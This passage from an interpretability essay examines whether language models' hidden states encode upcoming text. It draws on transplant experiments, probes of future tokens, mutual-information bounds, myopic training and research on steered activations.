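In the GPT-J experiment, "three tokens" is a distance in the text, because the target is the token at one exact position, given the true tokens before it.

"Five revealed tokens" compares the transplant's help with the help of revealing true text. If $s(K)$ is the average similarity after revealing $K$ true tokens, the transplant is equivalent to the $K$ at which $s(K)$ equals its own score. This measures how much the state helps, but not where in the paragraph it helps. How much a revealed token helps also depends on the material, so five tokens in Llama could represent less information about the subject than two in Gemma.

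A topic belongs to the paragraph as a whole, so it has no specific distance from the state. If a state leads to 100 tokens about volcanoes, calling this a horizon of 100 tokens would be misleading, because the state may not determine which word appears at any given position.

Exact words can fade within a few tokens while the topic persists. Suppose a model picks its most likely token 90% of the time, and any other choice changes the wording from there on. The chance that the text still follows the most likely wording after $k$ tokens is $0.9^k$, which is 59% after five tokens and 12% after twenty. Yet every possible continuation could still be about volcanoes. Adding a single word can also shift all the words after it. "Volcanoes form where plates meet" and "Most volcanoes form where plates meet" mean nearly the same thing, but no word is in the same position in both.

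*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the opposite direction, using a classifier that tries to identify a prompt from text generated long after it. The classifier eventually could no longer recover the prompt's details, phrasing or genre. It could still recover the prompt's language after 512 tokens, with a score of 0.81 for a small Qwen model, where guessing would give about 0.5.

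### What probes find

Probes need no receiving prompt, so they might seem to offer a cleaner estimate of the horizon. However, their estimates vary just as much.

In ordinary text, probes seem to predict only a short distance ahead. The accuracy of Ma and Rui's general-text probes fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens they did no better than guessing from word frequency. In their couplets, the rhyme word also came about eight tokens after the newline on average, but probes at the newline predicted it far better, so distance alone can't explain the failure in ordinary text. A word already in the poem heavily constrains the rhyme, whereas the eighth word of a random continuation usually has no such constraint.

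Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, studied chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. They trained a small network to predict upcoming tokens from single hidden states on 12 tasks. The true token was among the network's top five guesses more than half the time for only the next two tokens. The first of these is the ordinary next token, so the result reaches just one token beyond that.

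Even that figure comes from a favourable case, a Qwen2.5-7B model that the team had trained on the same tasks. Accuracy was much lower for the unmodified Qwen3-32B. Predictions reached further ahead on tasks where the reasoning follows a fixed pattern, such as counting digits one by one.

The same team tested whether the states predicted the final answer. In one task, the model had to decide whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times. The probe gave the right answer a probability of 51% after the second-to-last digit and 97% after the last. For common-sense questions, the probe often predicted the answer near the start, but it was less accurate than the model answering without any reasoning. This makes sense, because an answer is unlikely to be easy to read from a state before the model has computed it.

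Broad properties of a response are easier to predict. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the hidden states of prompts, before the model wrote anything. The probes predicted the length of the response, the number of reasoning steps, the animal in a story and the answer to a multiple-choice question, all better than chance. Dong and colleagues also tested the animal probe at later points in the story. Its accuracy fell in the middle of the story and recovered just before the animal appeared. They suggest that models outline first and then turn to local wording. But they trained the probes on prompt states, so the dip may partly reflect a change in how the model stores the information.

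Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, found that the horizon can also change within one text. They asked two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters for long lists of random guesses at people's heights, and fitted regressions from the hidden states to later numbers. The regressions were much less accurate for numbers further ahead, but at a fixed distance of eight tokens, or about three numbers, they improved as the list grew. They eventually explained nearly 80% of the variation for the Llama model and close to 100% for the Qwen model.

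Yan and colleagues argue that a human-written prompt leaves the model uncertain, and that it settles on a plan as its own text accumulates. A simpler explanation may be that the lists became repetitive because the models always chose the most likely token, and a repeating list is easy to predict from its own past. The percentages also measure how well each regression fitted just 69 lists using thousands of numbers per state, so some of the fit could be chance.

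Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compared tasks more directly by training small models from scratch. They compressed the hidden states into short codes and measured the mutual information between codes, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about another. In an artificial grammar, the information that the prompt's states gave about later states fell to about a fifth within ten tokens. When the task was to find a path through a network, the prompt's states held more information about the second intermediate point than the first. The team suggests the model works backwards from the goal.

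### Memory of the past and encoding of the future

The probe and transplant results all share an ambiguity. A model computes its hidden states from earlier text, which often indicates what comes next. The instructions to Gemma named the second topic, the requests to Llama listed the points to cover, and a poem's first line ends with the word to rhyme. A match between a hidden state and later text may therefore show only that the state retains this earlier information.

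In the digit-counting task used by Xu and colleagues, the length of the reasoning depends on the length of the input, which the model has already read. Early states seemed to predict how long the reasoning would be in that task, but the prediction was poor in a task without this shortcut.

In a strict sense, a state can never know more than the text. Let $x$ be the past text, $h = F(x)$ the hidden state and $y$ the continuation that the model samples. Because $x$ fully determines $h$, the mutual information $I$ satisfies

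$$I(h;\,y) \;\le\; I(x;\,y)$$

An ideal reader of the text could therefore predict the continuation at least as well as any reader of the state.

The state may also carry no less information about what follows than the past text does. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that different texts lead to different hidden states, and found no exceptions in billions of tests on six models. They also reconstructed exact input texts from the states. If no two texts share a state, the two sides of the inequality are equal. A newline's state then trivially contains information about the next paragraph, because it contains the whole past text in some form.

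States can differ in how much work they leave for the reader. A state that records "the user asked for volcanoes second" leaves nearly all of it, while a state that already favours a particular eruption leaves less. In practice, a single state also records much less than the theorem might suggest. The reconstruction method goes through the text one token at a time, using the state at each position, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise starts from the states of all tokens. A receiving model has only one column of states and no such search procedure.

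### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Even if a state does more than remember, the model may not have computed its content for later use. The distinction between pre-caching and breadcrumbs, which came up with the position scan in Gemma 2, concerns this question. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* also describes a way to measure the difference. With $\ell_j$ for the prediction error at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ for the model's weights as used at position $i$, ordinary training follows the gradient

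$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i \;+\; \sum_{i<j} \nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

The first sum improves each position's own prediction. The second rewards computation at one position that helps a later one, and so encourages pre-caching. Myopic training leaves out the second sum. A model trained this way can still use earlier states, but only their "breadcrumbs", which are features computed for other predictions that also happen to help the later one.

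The researchers first checked the method on an artificial task where computing ahead helps. The model sometimes had to sum a function's values over ten earlier inputs, which was much easier if it had already computed each value. When it had to give the sum 30% of the time, its error was 0.003 with ordinary training and 1.03 with myopic training, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero.

On real text, preparation mattered much less. A small GPT-2 model reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a version that couldn't use earlier positions. Breadcrumbs alone therefore provided about 94% of the benefit of using earlier positions. The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size, up to the largest model tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters. Gemma 2 9B and Gemma-3-27B are larger still, so they may pre-cache more.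 The training texts were only 64 tokens long, which left little room for preparing a paragraph.

A transplant can succeed with either breadcrumbs or pre-caching, since it shows only that the information is in the hidden state. Breadcrumbs are enough to explain the results for paragraph topics, because knowing the topic helps the model with its immediate prediction at the double newline, the first word of the paragraph. The rhyme in Gemma-3-27B is a better candidate for pre-caching, because the first word of a line usually depends very little on how the line will end.

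### A test with several open continuations

To distinguish a hidden state's memory of earlier text from a forecast of later text, a researcher needs texts that could continue in several ways. For example, the researcher could ask the model for a paragraph on floods and then one on another natural disaster of its choice, stop it at the double newline between the two paragraphs, and sample 100 continuations. Perhaps 60 would be about earthquakes and 30 about wildfires. After a differently worded paragraph on floods, those numbers might be reversed.

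The next step would be to transplant each newline state into a blank prompt, generate another 100 paragraphs and compare their shares with those of the original 100 continuations. The comparison has to use shares because the original continuations all start from the same state and differ only by chance. A different model of similar ability should also estimate the shares from the text. A copy of the source model wouldn't be suitable, because it could infer the source's preferences from the text and would do just as well as the transplants. If the transplants predicted the shares better than the different model did, the state would reflect something about the source model's choice that is hard to infer from the text.

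*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) found cases in GPT-3.5 where the final answer was still open and a single sampled token changed it.

The closest experiment so far is by Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* They resampled Llama-3.2-3B's reasoning at each token on ten problems to estimate how likely the model was to reach each answer. They then trained linear probes to predict these probabilities, either from Llama's states or from those of Gemma 2 2B given the same text. The average error (KL divergence) was 0.11 with Llama's states and 0.19 with Gemma's, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer.

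Llama's states therefore had an advantage, but using Gemma, a smaller model, to process the text gave about 90% of the same improvement over that simple guess. The remaining difference could come from information in Llama's states about its own tendencies, or just from Gemma processing the problems less well. Ten problems are too few to tell which. The target was also a final answer, so the result provides little evidence about whether the states carry the wording or topic of upcoming text.

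Zur and colleagues also found that the timing of an intervention matters. In one problem, they could steer Llama towards the answer "3% profit" until it wrote the word "loss", after which steering almost never worked. A hidden state may therefore have much more influence while the answer is still open than a few tokens later.

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, controlled for the prompt differently, by comparing two answers to the same question. A probe on hidden states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning ranked the correct answer above the incorrect one 74% of the time. The question's difficulty can't explain this result. But a language model fine-tuned to read those 48 tokens did about as well, which means much of the information was in the visible text. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a hidden-state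 probe for correct answers beat the best prompt-only predictor by at most three percentage points, which was within the noise.

The path-finding models provide somewhat better evidence that states can do more than copy the prompt. Each network had two correct paths and a decoy. When a model wrote one correct path, its earlier states held 7.6 times as much information about the other correct path as about the decoy. For longer paths, the ratio was only 1.45. A copy of the network would presumably not favour the correct path, so the model had partly distinguished it from the decoy. The model never wrote this other path, so a state can evidently encode possible continuations as well as the actual one. The same may be true of a transplanted state that leads to a different but suitable paragraph.

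None of these studies transplanted a state into a neutral prompt, so the full version of the test is still missing.

### Content in several tokens

A single-token transplant would also miss content that the model spreads over several positions. This seems to be a modest problem for predicting the next token. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained a small model on web text and found that the final token held most of the relevant information in the last 16 tokens, though the other 15 added some. Information about a topic or a rhyme might be more spread out, since the model can retrieve it from earlier positions when needed.

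*The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) suggests the same for general meaning. Averaging the states of many generated tokens represented the content better than any single token's state did. This is only indirect evidence about upcoming text, because the model had already written those tokens and averaging also smooths out noise.

One remedy is to transplant the hidden states of a paragraph's last ten tokens together with that of the double newline. Those states would also carry more information about the earlier text, which makes the memory problem worse. A suitable control would put the same ten tokens into the receiving prompt as ordinary text, with no transplanted states. When the next paragraph changes the subject, those tokens reveal little about it, so any advantage for the transplant would have to come from the states. The states could still be carrying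 information about an earlier instruction, so the test would also need texts that could plausibly continue in several ways.

### Combinations that no text produces

A transplant also puts the model in a situation that ordinary text can't create. The result from Nikolaou and colleagues implies that the arena example's state for "in" can come from only one text, "Madison Square Garden is located in". The receiving run combines that state with the states of "Tell me something". No prompt could produce both, because it would have to begin in two different ways.

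Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that steered states almost never equal the states of any real prompt. Even if someone chose the steering vector to force an exact match at one token, the two runs would almost surely differ at the next. The proof assumes that the vector is still present at later tokens, so it doesn't directly cover a single transplant. But a similar concern applies, since every token after a transplant attends to a mix of transplanted and original states.

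These proofs concern exact equality and don't measure how unusual the combination is for the model. In tests on three small models, Mishra and colleagues searched for the tokens whose natural states were closest to the steered ones. These tokens usually spelled out the original prompt, and the model responded to that text as it did without steering. So the steered states were usually closer to those of their own prompt than to those of any other the search considered, yet they led to behaviour that the prompt didn't produce. Mishra and colleagues warn that such behaviour may not reflect what a model does under ordinary prompting.

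I think combining a transplanted state with an unnatural context makes failures harder to interpret than successes. The combination could easily confuse the model, but it is unlikely to make the model write about the right one of 20 topics by accident. Some confusion does seem to occur, since Llama's transplanted paragraphs were less often coherent than its regenerated ones. Some paragraphs may therefore have missed the subject because of the foreign context, not because the state lacked the topic. This problem affects the rhyme swaps much less, because the two first lines differed in only one word, so it is a poor explanation for the null results in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B.
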